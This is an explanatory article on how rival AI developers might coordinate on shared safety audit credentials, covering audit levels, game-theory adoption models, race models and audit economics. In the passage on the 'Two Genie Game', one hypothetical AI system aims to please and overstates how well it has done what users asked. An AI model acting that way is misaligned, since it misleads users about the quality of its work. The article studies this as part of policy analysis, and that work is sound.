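# Coordination among competing AI developers on shared safety audit credentials

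## What a shared safety audit credential is

A safety audit credential is a public statement by an independent auditor that an AI developer, or one of its systems, met a named standard on a named date. The credential is shared when several rival developers hold it under the same standard, and when buyers, insurers, investors, governments and the rivals themselves act on it instead of doing their own checks. The UL mark on electrical appliances works similarly. Competing manufacturers submit their products to the same tests, and shoppers can rely on the mark without understanding wiring.

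As of early December 2026, the leading AI developers shared no such credential. They test their own models and bring in outside testers, but each developer negotiates its own terms with each tester. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers start from different assumptions about who might cause what harm, score results by different rules and often don't state what counts as a pass, which makes comparison between assessments "difficult or meaningless". A hospital choosing between two chatbots may therefore have a long technical report on each but no way to rank them for safety. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, worked on policy at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. He said of the developers, "They kind of write their own rules" (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent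 AI safety audits*).

Firms in other trades have organised shared inspection themselves. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) offer this story as a guide for AI in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because a qualified technician could have spotted the fault in that boiler, and no inspection method for AI models is as well established.

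### Evaluation, audit, certificate and licence

A *model evaluation* measures something about a model, typically by giving it questions or tasks and scoring its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the conditions under which SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its release. OpenAI agreed to five business days, but SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. An evaluation produces a finding about one model, under one set of conditions, in the time available.

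An *audit* compares findings with a claim the developer has made or a standard it ought to meet. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. Evaluations can supply part of the evidence. The auditor may also read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, interview staff, or check who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

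A *certificate* is a formal statement that may follow an audit. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) defines certification as a third party's attestation that something meets specified requirements. The guide to the field from NIST, the US standards agency, groups testing, inspection and audit under "determination" and lists attestation separately. An audit can therefore end without a certificate, because the developer failed or only wanted private advice. A safety audit credential is a certificate in this sense, and it is no more reliable than the audit it is based on.

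A *licence* is permission, and only an authority that can forbid the activity can grant it. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary on the US government's testing programme of 2026, argues that the programme was voluntary on paper but had become a de facto licensing regime for the most capable models, and that nobody, including officials, knew what a developer had to do to pass. If that is right, American developers in effect needed a licence but had no public standard to meet. A voluntary credential, by contrast, has a public standard but isn't legally required. Some proposals combine licences with voluntary credentials. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes and attacks one from the nonprofit Fathom. The government would license private verifiers, known as independent verification organisations, and developers who chose to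 get a certificate from one would receive partial protection from liability.

### How a scheme works

The scheme is the whole arrangement behind a credential, and it starts from a standard, the written list of what a developer must do or show. Auditors can work without a common standard by auditing each company against its own policies, but Brundage and colleagues point out that confirming a trivial promise, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system", has limited value. Rivals who each pass an audit of their own promises may also have met very different requirements.

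An accreditor decides which auditors may issue the credential and checks their work. The National Research Council's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (1995) treats accreditation as a separate level above assessment. Parts of that level now exist for AI. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports a planned national list of accredited firms that test AI systems. According to Tarre's *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (2026), CREST, which accredits cybersecurity firms, launched a standard and accreditation in August 2026 for companies that test the security of AI systems. Both programmes accredit the firms that do the testing and do not certify AI developers.

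The developer that obtains the credential is its holder, and anyone who acts on it is a relying party. A relying party will usually see only a summary of the audit, so it depends on other people's rules about who may issue the credential, how long it lasts and what ends it. Many of these rules are still unsettled for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) listed who licenses the auditors and who pays them among the questions to watch at a Washington policy event on 1 December 2026.

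In an invented example, a developer called Northlake applies for a credential that covers its defences against the use of its model in cyberattacks. It signs the same contract as every other applicant, with a fee that does not depend on the result, and the scheme assigns an accredited auditor. The auditor tests the model with its safety filters on and off, reads the internal risk assessments and interviews the people who decide on releases. It finds that the filters fail in one language, and Northlake repairs them. Northlake may correct factual errors in the draft report but may not change its conclusions. A reviewer who took no part in the testing then decides to issue the credential. The public statement gives the standard, the date, the model version, the filter settings and the depth of the audit, while the full report goes to Northlake's board. A bank buys the model without running its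 own tests, and an insurer lowers Northlake's premium.

Eight months later, Northlake gives the model the ability to run code on customers' machines. The scheme's rules count that as a material change, so the credential goes under review. Northlake is in a hurry and refuses to hand over the new test logs, and the auditor infers that the tests went badly. Northlake appeals and loses. The scheme then withdraws the credential and records the date in a public register. The bank must now decide what to do about a product it already uses.

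Most of these steps are ordinary practice elsewhere. A draft standard on certification schemes from ISO, the international standards organisation, covers selection, determination, review, decision, attestation, surveillance, and complaints and appeals. The steps after a credential is issued are harder for AI than for most products, because developers may change models, filters and tools within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want credentials to lapse or drop to a lower grade automatically once the assumptions behind them fail, but they acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

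### The AI Assurance Levels

A relying party also needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion. A high level doesn't by itself mean the developer is safe, because an auditor could be very sure that a company's safeguards are poor. The cost figures below come from the paper, which describes them as having "very high uncertainty".

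| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safety filters on or off; a small amount of internal information | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the models' inner workings; safety documents, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
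| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. After three weeks, it might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. It could not rule out that a more skilled tester would have found such evidence, or that the company keeps a more dangerous model in-house. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at this level.

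At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly. It reruns a sample of the company's evaluations, checks whether staff followed the release procedure, and confirms that the model it is examining is the one customers use. This is enough to catch negligence and selective reporting of good results. The auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

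AAL-3 largely drops that assumption and puts everything the company does in scope. The auditor can track the company's use of computing power, so it can state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. Someone other than the developer must pay, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. Very sophisticated deception remains possible, for instance through tampering with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is for relying parties who expect the company to cheat whenever it can. Several independently chosen teams work in parallel, and whistleblowers can earn bounties. The paper compares the result to the verification of arms control treaties. One suggested use is an agreement between the United States and China on minimum safety standards.

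The paper recommends AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front, for example those that had a system within three months of the best at some point in the previous year. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026. At both recommended levels, the auditor presumes a good deal of honesty from the company. That may satisfy a corporate buyer, but a rival that suspects the company of cutting corners has less reason to accept it, and a shared credential is also supposed to win rivals' trust.

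The AALs are still a proposal, which the paper describes as "preliminary sketches". Several contributors work for organisations that carry out assessments or could sell them, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. The scale would also need a detailed standard. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and asks for a more ambitious "gold standard", with frameworks that people can compare across audits.

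Even a sketch of the scale shows that the word "audit" can mean very different things. Suppose two developers each announce that an independent safety audit found no serious problem. One had an AAL-1 audit of its main chatbot. The other had an AAL-2 audit that lasted eight months and covered its release decisions. The AAL-1 auditor may be right about the chatbot but not know that the same company runs a riskier model internally, an error that Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". Nobody could tell from the announcements how the two results differ. Two audits at the same level can differ just as much if one auditor applied a demanding standard and the other applied only the company's own policy. A usable credential therefore has to state both the standard and the level. Governments have not settled the matter either. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep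 AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit at all.

### Some terms from game theory

Whether a developer adopts a credential, and how seriously it treats the requirements, depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices.

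An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, where no party gains by changing only its own choice. Supermarket shoppers, for example, spread out until the queues are about equally long, and then no one saves time by switching. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be bad for everyone involved.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Two shops compete on the same street, and both owners would like Sundays off. If one shop closes, the other can open and take its customers, and if one opens, the other loses trade unless it opens too. Each owner therefore does better by opening, whatever the other does, and both end up working Sundays for the same weekly takings they would have had with the day off. A promise to close does not help unless an owner who breaks it faces a penalty.

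In a *coordination game*, each party's best choice is to do what enough of the others do. For example, each person in a group of friends wants to use the messaging app that the rest use. Everyone using the old app is an equilibrium, and so is everyone using a new one. The friends can stay on the old app for years even if they would all prefer the new one, because anyone who switches alone has nobody to message.

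A *convention* is a stable outcome of a coordination game that each party keeps to because it expects the others to. Driving on the right in France is an example. The law requires it, but French drivers would keep right even without the law because oncoming drivers do.

A shared credential could involve both kinds of game. A developer's choice of credential is public, and each developer has some reason to choose the one that buyers and rivals recognise, as with the messaging app. The amount of safety work behind the credential is mostly hidden, and a developer may save time and money by doing less of it whatever the others do, as with the shops on Sunday. Coordination therefore has two parts, getting rivals to adopt a credential and keeping holders and auditors honest afterwards. The first can succeed without the second, as it did with the credit-rating agencies before the crash of 2008.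 They had government certification and plenty of business, but Scholl recounts that a bank that could not get the top rating for a package of loans from one agency would take it to a more compliant one.

Direct evidence on either part is scarce, because the leading AI developers have not yet had a common credential to adopt or cheat on. Most of the available evidence comes from formal models, laboratory games and other industries, whose products, buyers and penalties differ from those in AI.

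## Models of when rivals adopt a common credential

Researchers can use a formal model to work out what follows if developers weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a credential in a certain way, and so which of these factors deserve the most attention. The model cannot predict whether a particular developer will adopt the credential. The philosophy of convention is the natural starting point for modeling a shared credential.

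### Conventions and focal points

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a dropped phone call. One person should ring back while the other waits, because if both ring, both find the line busy, and if both wait, the call isn't reconnected. As with driving on the right, each person wants to do their part as long as the others do theirs. Lewis adds that a pattern is a convention only if another was also possible, which is the sense in which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls conventions "up to us". In the phone example, either the original caller or the other person could be the one to ring back.

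A convention lasts only if people know what to expect from one another, a point the encyclopedia's entry *Common Knowledge* traces to an argument David Hume made in 1740. Lewis was the first to analyse common knowledge explicitly. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is a reason for a credential to have a public register. A developer that hears privately that two rivals plan to get the credential can't tell whether those rivals are counting on it to do the same.

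Lewis's conditions explain why a convention lasts once it exists, but not how people settle on one. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed an answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, at noon. There may be nicer places to wait, but each person could guess that the other would think of the station. Schelling called such an option a *focal point*. An audit standard could become focal because a government agency published it or because it came first, though neither would make it a good standard.

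Conventions can also form and shift without anyone planning it. In Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), people from a large population meet at random. Each looks at a sample of what others did recently and chooses the best response, but occasionally someone makes a mistake or tries something new. A convention may last a long time, but enough mistakes close together will eventually overturn it. If mistakes are rare and there are two possible conventions, the population spends nearly all its time in the one that takes more mistakes to leave, which may not be the one people would prefer.

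### Five developers and one credential

In this invented example, five developers each decide every year whether to hold a shared credential. Holding it costs 4, in arbitrary units. Each holder receives 1.5 for every holder, including itself, because buyers and insurers give more attention to a credential that many developers have. A developer without the credential receives none of this but gains an amount *g* for each rival that holds it, because the audits slow those rivals down.

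Let *k* be the number of rivals that already hold the credential. A developer that adopts it earns 1.5(*k* + 1) − 4, and one that stays out earns *gk*. Adopting is therefore better when 1.5(*k* + 1) − 4 > *gk*, which simplifies to

*k*(1.5 − *g*) > 2.5.

| Rivals that hold it (*k*) | Earnings from adopting | Staying out, *g* = 0 | Staying out, *g* = 0.5 | Staying out, *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
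| 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

At *g* = 0, a developer gains nothing from its rivals' audits. It benefits from adopting the credential once two rivals hold it, so the tipping point is two. Three founders can sustain the credential by themselves, since each has two rivals that hold it and earns 0.5. The fourth developer then earns 2 by joining, and the fifth earns 3.5. Getting started is difficult because a lone holder loses 2.5, which makes a world with no holders stable too.

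At *g* = 0.5, the tipping point is three. Three founders would each earn 0.5, but any one of them could earn 1 by leaving. An outsider could earn 2 by joining instead of 1.5 by staying out, so the result depends on who moves first. If an outsider joins, all four holders do better by staying, and the fifth developer follows. If a founder leaves, the other two lose money and leave too. Four founders would stay even if no one else joined. Each member's choice depends on how many *others* hold the credential, so a group can hold without newcomers only if it is at least one larger than the tipping point.

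At *g* = 1, a developer does better to stay out however many rivals hold the credential. Even when all four rivals hold it, the developer earns 3.5 by joining them and 4 by staying out. All five therefore stay out and earn nothing, although each would earn 3.5 if all adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the shops that open on Sundays. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once *g* exceeds 0.875. Just below that value, universal adoption is stable but fragile, because if one developer left, each of the other four would do better to leave too.

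Young's method counts how many developers must act against their own interest, by mistake, to move the group toward or away from full adoption. At *g* = 0, two mistaken adoptions can start a move to full adoption, while it takes three mistaken departures to put full adoption at risk. At *g* = 0.5, it takes three mistaken adoptions to start the move and only two mistaken departures to put full adoption at risk. Over a very long time, the five developers would therefore mostly hold the credential in the first case and mostly not hold it in the second, even though universal adoption is better for all of them in both.

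Lower costs can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose simpler audits cut the cost from 4 to 3. At *g* = 1, a developer whose four rivals all hold the credential then earns 4.5 by holding it and 4 by leaving, so universal adoption is stable. If even one rival lacks the credential, the developer earns the same either way. A subsidy of 1 for each holder or a penalty of 1 for each developer that stays out would have the same effect as the cheaper audit.

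How long a subsidy must last depends on *g*. At *g* = 0.5, a sponsor could get the first three developers to join by paying them slightly more than 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 respectively, and the last two would join without payment. The sponsor could then stop, because each of the five would earn 3.5 by staying and only 2 by leaving. At *g* = 1, the sponsor can never stop, because each of the five needs slightly more than 0.5 every year to stay. These payments total about 2.5 a year and protect a joint gain of 17.5.

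In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code for how researchers document and check safety claims. He calls the reluctance of any laboratory to adopt it alone a "classic coordination failure", but the problem he describes is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because rivals that skip the extra work move faster, and he says speed brings advantages in funding, hiring and market position. A temporary push would not fix that, and the remedies he proposes are lasting changes to the payoffs. Conferences and journals would reject safety papers that lack independent verification, funders would set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for it, and regulators and public buyers would ask for compliance with the code. Navaie concedes that none of this removes the disadvantage for a laboratory that competes purely on capability.

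### When rivals can respond

The developers may do better at *g* = 1 if they expect to meet again. Suppose all five hold the credential, and each has announced that it will drop the credential if anyone else does. One developer openly drops it, and the others need *L* periods to respond, perhaps because their contracts with customers commit them to keeping it. The developer that left earns 4 in each of those periods and nothing afterwards, whereas it would have earned 3.5 in every period if it had stayed.

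Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a developer gives to the next period compared with this one. The total value of staying is 3.5/(1 − δ), and the total value of leaving is 4(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good when 3.5 ≥ 4(1 − δ^L), which is the same as

δ^L ≥ 1/8.

With δ = 0.9, universal adoption survives even if rivals take 19 periods to respond. With δ = 0.5, it survives a delay of three periods but not four. If the credential costs 5 instead of 4, the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 3/8, and developers with δ = 0.9 can tolerate a delay of only nine periods. If it costs 3.75, they can tolerate 26.

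Even a patient developer can have a low δ if it thinks the next model might settle the competition for good, because it then has little reason to care about later periods. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, notes that very rapid progress could make responsible development resemble a game that companies play only once, which gives them less reason to cooperate.

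After one developer leaves, the four remaining holders would earn 2 each if they all kept the credential and nothing if they all dropped it, so as a group they would rather not carry out their threat. A developer that knows this may expect forgiveness. The calculation also assumes that everyone sees the exit. A holder that keeps the credential but secretly does less of the work behind it could delay the response until the others find out.

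### Which standard?

Rivals who all want a common credential may still disagree about which standard it should use. Take *g* = 0 again, where adoption is easiest. Three of the five developers are ready for standard A. The other two have built their procedures around standard B, and switching to A would cost them an extra 2.5 each.

The three adopt A and earn 0.5 each. If only one of the other two joins them, it receives 6 and pays 6.5, a loss of 0.5. If both join, each receives 7.5 and gains 1. So each wants to join only if the other does too. Two developers can't sustain B by themselves either, since each would lose 1.

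Now suppose that adopting B would likewise cost A's three supporters an extra 2.5. If everyone used B, its two supporters would earn 3.5 each and the other three would earn 1 each. Every developer prefers either standard to none, but would earn 2.5 more under the one it supports. Each camp may hold out, hoping the other gives in, leaving them without a common credential in the meantime.

A general subsidy for audits doesn't settle this dispute, because it makes both standards more attractive by the same amount. A focal point or a side payment might settle it. A's supporters have more to gain in total, and could pay each of the others 1 to adapt and still come out ahead. The developers could also agree that an audit under one standard counts towards the other, which would reduce the extra 2.5.

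### Why a rival's caution is worth something

The five-developer example assumes a value for *g*, but models of races to build powerful AI explain where such a gain could come from. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system, and a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates this model, in which each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1 that determines how likely it is to avoid disaster.

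In the case of two teams that know each other's abilities, each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. The stronger team has a lead of Δ, measured on the same scale as safety. The weaker team will cut its precautions until winning at that level of safety would be no better for it than letting the leader win. The leader can be at most Δ safer than the weaker team and still stay in front. The leader's safety level is therefore Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

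With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If enmity stays at 0.5 but the lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 80%. A small lead is dangerous because the leader can't be very cautious without losing. By the same logic, a team that slows down for an audit gives an advantage to a rival that doesn't.

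According to *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, the paper finds that knowing how close the race is also increases the danger, because it gives teams more reason to cut corners. This would be a problem for audit summaries that include capability results, because a runner-up could learn from them that it has nearly caught up.

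But this result depends on the race being a single event. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose over time how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports their finding that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace. The results plausibly differ because a team in a single race can use information about capabilities to work out how much safety it must give up to win, while a firm in a continuing relationship can use it to check that its rival is still holding back. Whether audits should reveal capabilities to rivals may thus depend on which kind of race the developers are in.

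There may also be no strong race. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies which enter a market later often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They say their paper analyzes more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If being first brings no advantage, *g* is close to zero and developers mainly have to settle who adopts the credential first.

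### Trust

Armstrong and colleagues' teams cannot make promises. Askell and colleagues ask what would make it rational for a company to develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will too. In their two-company model, a company earns *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it alone cooperates, *c* if only the other does, and *d* if neither does. It believes that the other will cooperate with probability *p*. It should cooperate when

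*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

A company therefore has more reason to cooperate if it is more confident that the other will (a higher *p*), if mutual cooperation is worth more (a higher *a*), or if cooperating alone hurts less (a higher *b*). It also has more reason if it would gain less by taking advantage of the other (a lower *c*) or if the outcome when neither cooperates is worse (a lower *d*).

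The condition gives the minimum trust a developer needs in the five-developer example. Suppose a developer thinks its four rivals will either all adopt the credential or all stay out. Then *a* is 3.5, *b* is −2.5, *c* is 4*g* and *d* is 0. At *g* = 0, the developer should adopt if it thinks the chance that the others will adopt is above about 42%. At *g* = 0.5, that chance must be above 62.5%. At *g* = 1, the developer should stay out even if it is certain the others will adopt.

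A refund can reduce how confident a developer must be that its rivals will adopt. If the scheme refunds 1.5 of the cost to any developer whose rivals all fail to adopt, then at *g* = 0.5 the loss from adopting alone falls from 2.5 to 1, and the necessary confidence falls from 62.5% to 40%. If everyone joins, the scheme pays no refunds. At *g* = 1 a refund has no effect, because a developer would stay out even if it were sure the others would adopt.

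Askell and colleagues admit that their model simplifies cooperation. Real companies can invest in safety to varying degrees, may neglect it unintentionally, and may disagree about whether someone has broken a promise. A credential could help resolve such disagreements if its standard makes clear what counts as compliance. They also explain why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, don't all reduce safety to a minimum. They argue that the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make these companies bear more of the cost of failures.

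### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds penalties for broken promises. Two developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds, and each is either safe or unsafe throughout. An unsafe developer avoids the cost of precautions and, in most of the paper's calculations, moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. But with probability *p_r* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

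With the paper's numbers and a disaster risk of 60%, two safe developers earn about 51 per round each and two unsafe ones about 31. An unsafe developer earns about 61 against a safe one, which earns less than 1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 75%, the unsafe developer earns only about 38 against a safe one, so the best reply to a safe rival is to be safe. This is now a coordination game, but a developer that is unsure about its rival still does better on average by being unsafe. Above roughly 78%, such a developer does better on average by being safe. Below about 33%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. Han and colleagues see a conflict between individual and collective interest only between about 33% and 78%.

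Han and colleagues then let developers pledge before the race to act safely. The pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. A developer that pledges and then acts unsafely may suffer a penalty that slows it down, while one that refuses to pledge may take risks without penalty. Either an outside institution or the other developer can impose the penalty, though the other developer also slows itself down by doing so. They simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well.

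In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful strategy is to pledge, act safely if the other developer also pledges, and punish it if it cheats. A player with this strategy acts unsafely against anyone who refuses to pledge, so a developer no longer benefits from staying out and racing against a rival that has slowed down. In the notation of the five-developer example, *g* falls towards zero. A credential could have the same effect if it came into force only once enough rivals had signed up. Penalties still matter, because some players who pledge and then cheat survive when punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat. Punishment by an outside institution produces similar results, but they are weaker in the conflict range if its penalty is smaller.

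Han and colleagues also find that voluntary pledges do better than penalties applied to all unsafe behaviour. When the risk of disaster is low, cheap and effective universal penalties suppress risk-taking that the model counts as beneficial, which is the "over-regulation" in the paper's title. Under voluntary pledges, developers who openly refuse to pledge can keep taking those risks.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. The model counts only what the two developers earn and leaves out the harm a disaster does to people outside the industry. Two reckless developers therefore count as a good outcome for society at a risk of 30%. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, safe development would be better for society overall at any risk above about 3%, and most of the region where Han and colleagues warn against over-regulation would disappear. The case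 for enforceable pledges in the conflict range is stronger, but it assumes that players can see unsafe behaviour and punish it promptly. Experiments are also needed to test whether people behave as these models predict.

### Who suffers the disaster

Race models differ on the effect of risk mainly because they differ on who suffers the damage. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes an earlier version of the race in Han and colleagues' paper. In that version, a developer that ignores precautions risks a setback to itself, and the chance of a setback rises in proportion to how often it ignores them. If the risk is high enough, developers become careful out of self-interest.

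*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that harms both players, whichever one causes it. A player that expects its rival to go ahead faces the catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so the size of the damage doesn't affect its choice, and both players race. A report that AI is more dangerous than people thought would therefore make developers more cautious in the first model but have no effect in this one.

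Real accidents could do both kinds of harm. A developer whose model helps someone attack a power grid would probably lose customers and face lawsuits, while most of the damage would fall on other people. The more of that damage the law makes the developer pay for, the closer its situation is to the model with personal risk. A developer that expects to pay for its own accidents has a reason to buy a good audit even if no rival does.

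An audit may also expose recklessness before an accident happens. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), unsafe developers are sometimes found out, and customers then refuse their products. Audits that rivals and buyers trust would presumably make discovery more likely. How much this would matter to a developer depends on what it would lose. With the numbers in Han and colleagues' paper, the two developers share a market benefit of 4 per round, while the final prize works out at 100 per round. Discovery would therefore hardly affect a developer's decision unless it threatened the prize as well as the developer's share of the 4.

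### What buyers notice

In the five-developer example, each additional holder makes the credential worth 1.5 more to all the others, but only if buyers care about the credential. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models the buyers' side. Its players are users choosing between two AI systems, rather than developers deciding whether to undergo an audit. One system aims to please and overstates how well it has done what users asked. The other checks its possible answers for harm, and sometimes asks questions, proposes a different request or refuses.

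In the model, users are villagers choosing between two genies, one careful and one pleasing, which stand for the AI systems. The villagers compare experiences and tend to switch to whichever genie seems better. Newcomers find the careful genie slow and unhelpful. As more villagers use it, they learn more about both genies, and the pleasing one's exaggerations become harder to believe. Under certain conditions, the careful genie very probably takes over once its share of users passes a critical level, while below that level the village tends to drift back to the pleasing genie.

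Lewis-Sandy's results also depend on the size of the community. If the critical share is 40%, his condition guarantees that the careful genie has the long-run advantage in a community with more than ten independent sources of opinion. But a large community may take too long to adopt it. Without coordination, the community has to wait for a chance run of early adopters, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the community's size. This favours having founders commit together over adding individual buyers slowly.

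The process relies on users being able to tell, at least in hindsight, that a system did not do what it claimed. This is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot that botches a tax return, but much less so for the dangers that frontier audits cover, such as help with a biological weapon, because an ordinary customer may see no sign of the problem until it is too late. A hospital or bank might then have no experience of its own that favours the developer with the credential, and would need an insurer or regulator to give it a reason to care. Even in the model, takeover is possible under almost no conditions when shared experience corrects the pleasing genie's exaggerations no more strongly than newcomers underrate the careful genie.

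The careful genie can also take over and leave the village worse off. It audits itself, and its audit gives different weights to greed, ego, aggression and deceit. If the villagers told it that they care most about honesty, it grants a greedy request honestly, which pleases the person who made it but does harm to the rest of the village that appears years later. Lewis-Sandy finds that this can happen when the audit's weights differ enough from the community's values and the genie is substantially more useful to each user than its competitor. Once everyone uses it, the village has no other genie to compare it with, and nothing in the model leads the village to correct the mistake.

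The model isn't backed by data, and independent auditors could catch errors that a system's audit of itself would miss. But a shared credential could get stuck in the same way. The five developers' payoffs depend on how many of them hold the credential and what it costs, not on whether the audits find anything dangerous. A weak standard that buyers accept would pass the tipping point as easily as a strong one, and more easily if it were cheaper.

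## Models of verification costs and auditors' incentives

If five developers sell to the same 20 large buyers and every buyer insists on its own audit, the developers go through 100 audits, compared with five under a shared credential. At the rough AAL-1 prices that Brundage and colleagues give, the 100 audits would cost $30–60 million and the five would cost $1.5–3 million. Sharing also limits how many outsiders see a developer's secrets. If each audit carries a 1% risk of a leak, a developer that hosts 20 audits has an 18% chance of at least one leak.

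But one mistake in a shared audit misleads every buyer. Suppose a developer's system has a serious fault that any one audit has a 10% chance of missing. With 20 separate audits, one for each buyer, an average of two buyers will wrongly think the system is safe, and the others may warn them. With one shared audit, the average is still two, but there is a 90% chance that no buyer is misled and a 10% chance that all 20 are.

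Separate audits protect buyers less than this suggests if the auditors all use similar tests, because they will tend to miss the same faults. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe an extreme case in which AI systems check other AI systems' work. The checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, so the amount of work that counts as verified can rise while its actual quality falls. A scheme could spend some of what it saves on a second audit by a team with different methods. That would make ten audits instead of 100, and if the two teams' errors were independent, the chance of missing the fault would fall from 10% to 1%.

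### Who volunteers for an audit

Economists have long asked whether sellers will reveal their quality voluntarily. The classic answer, which Asseyer and Weksler trace to work by Viscusi, Grossman and Hart, Grossman, and Milgrom between 1978 and 1981, is that they will if proving it is free. In the simplest version, developers' qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Developers know their own quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody gets an audit, buyers expect 0.5 from everyone, so any developer above 0.5 would gain from a free audit that proves its quality. Once those developers have been audited, the rest average only 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 wants an audit too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only the worst developers stay silent.

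It breaks down when audits cost money. Let an audit cost *c*, and let *t* be the quality at which a developer is indifferent about getting one. It would earn *t* − *c* with the audit. Without it, the developer earns *t*/2, the average quality of the developers that stay silent. These are equal when

*t* = 2*c*.

Developers above 2*c* get audited and the rest don't.

| Cost of an audit (*c*) | Share of developers audited | Price a silent developer gets | Audit spending per developer, on average |
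|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |

At a cost of 0.5, even a perfect developer has nothing to gain from being audited. Duplicated audits reach that cost if each of the 20 buyers demands its own at 0.025, and then no developer volunteers. The cost falls to 0.025 if all 20 buyers accept the same audit, and 95% of developers get one.

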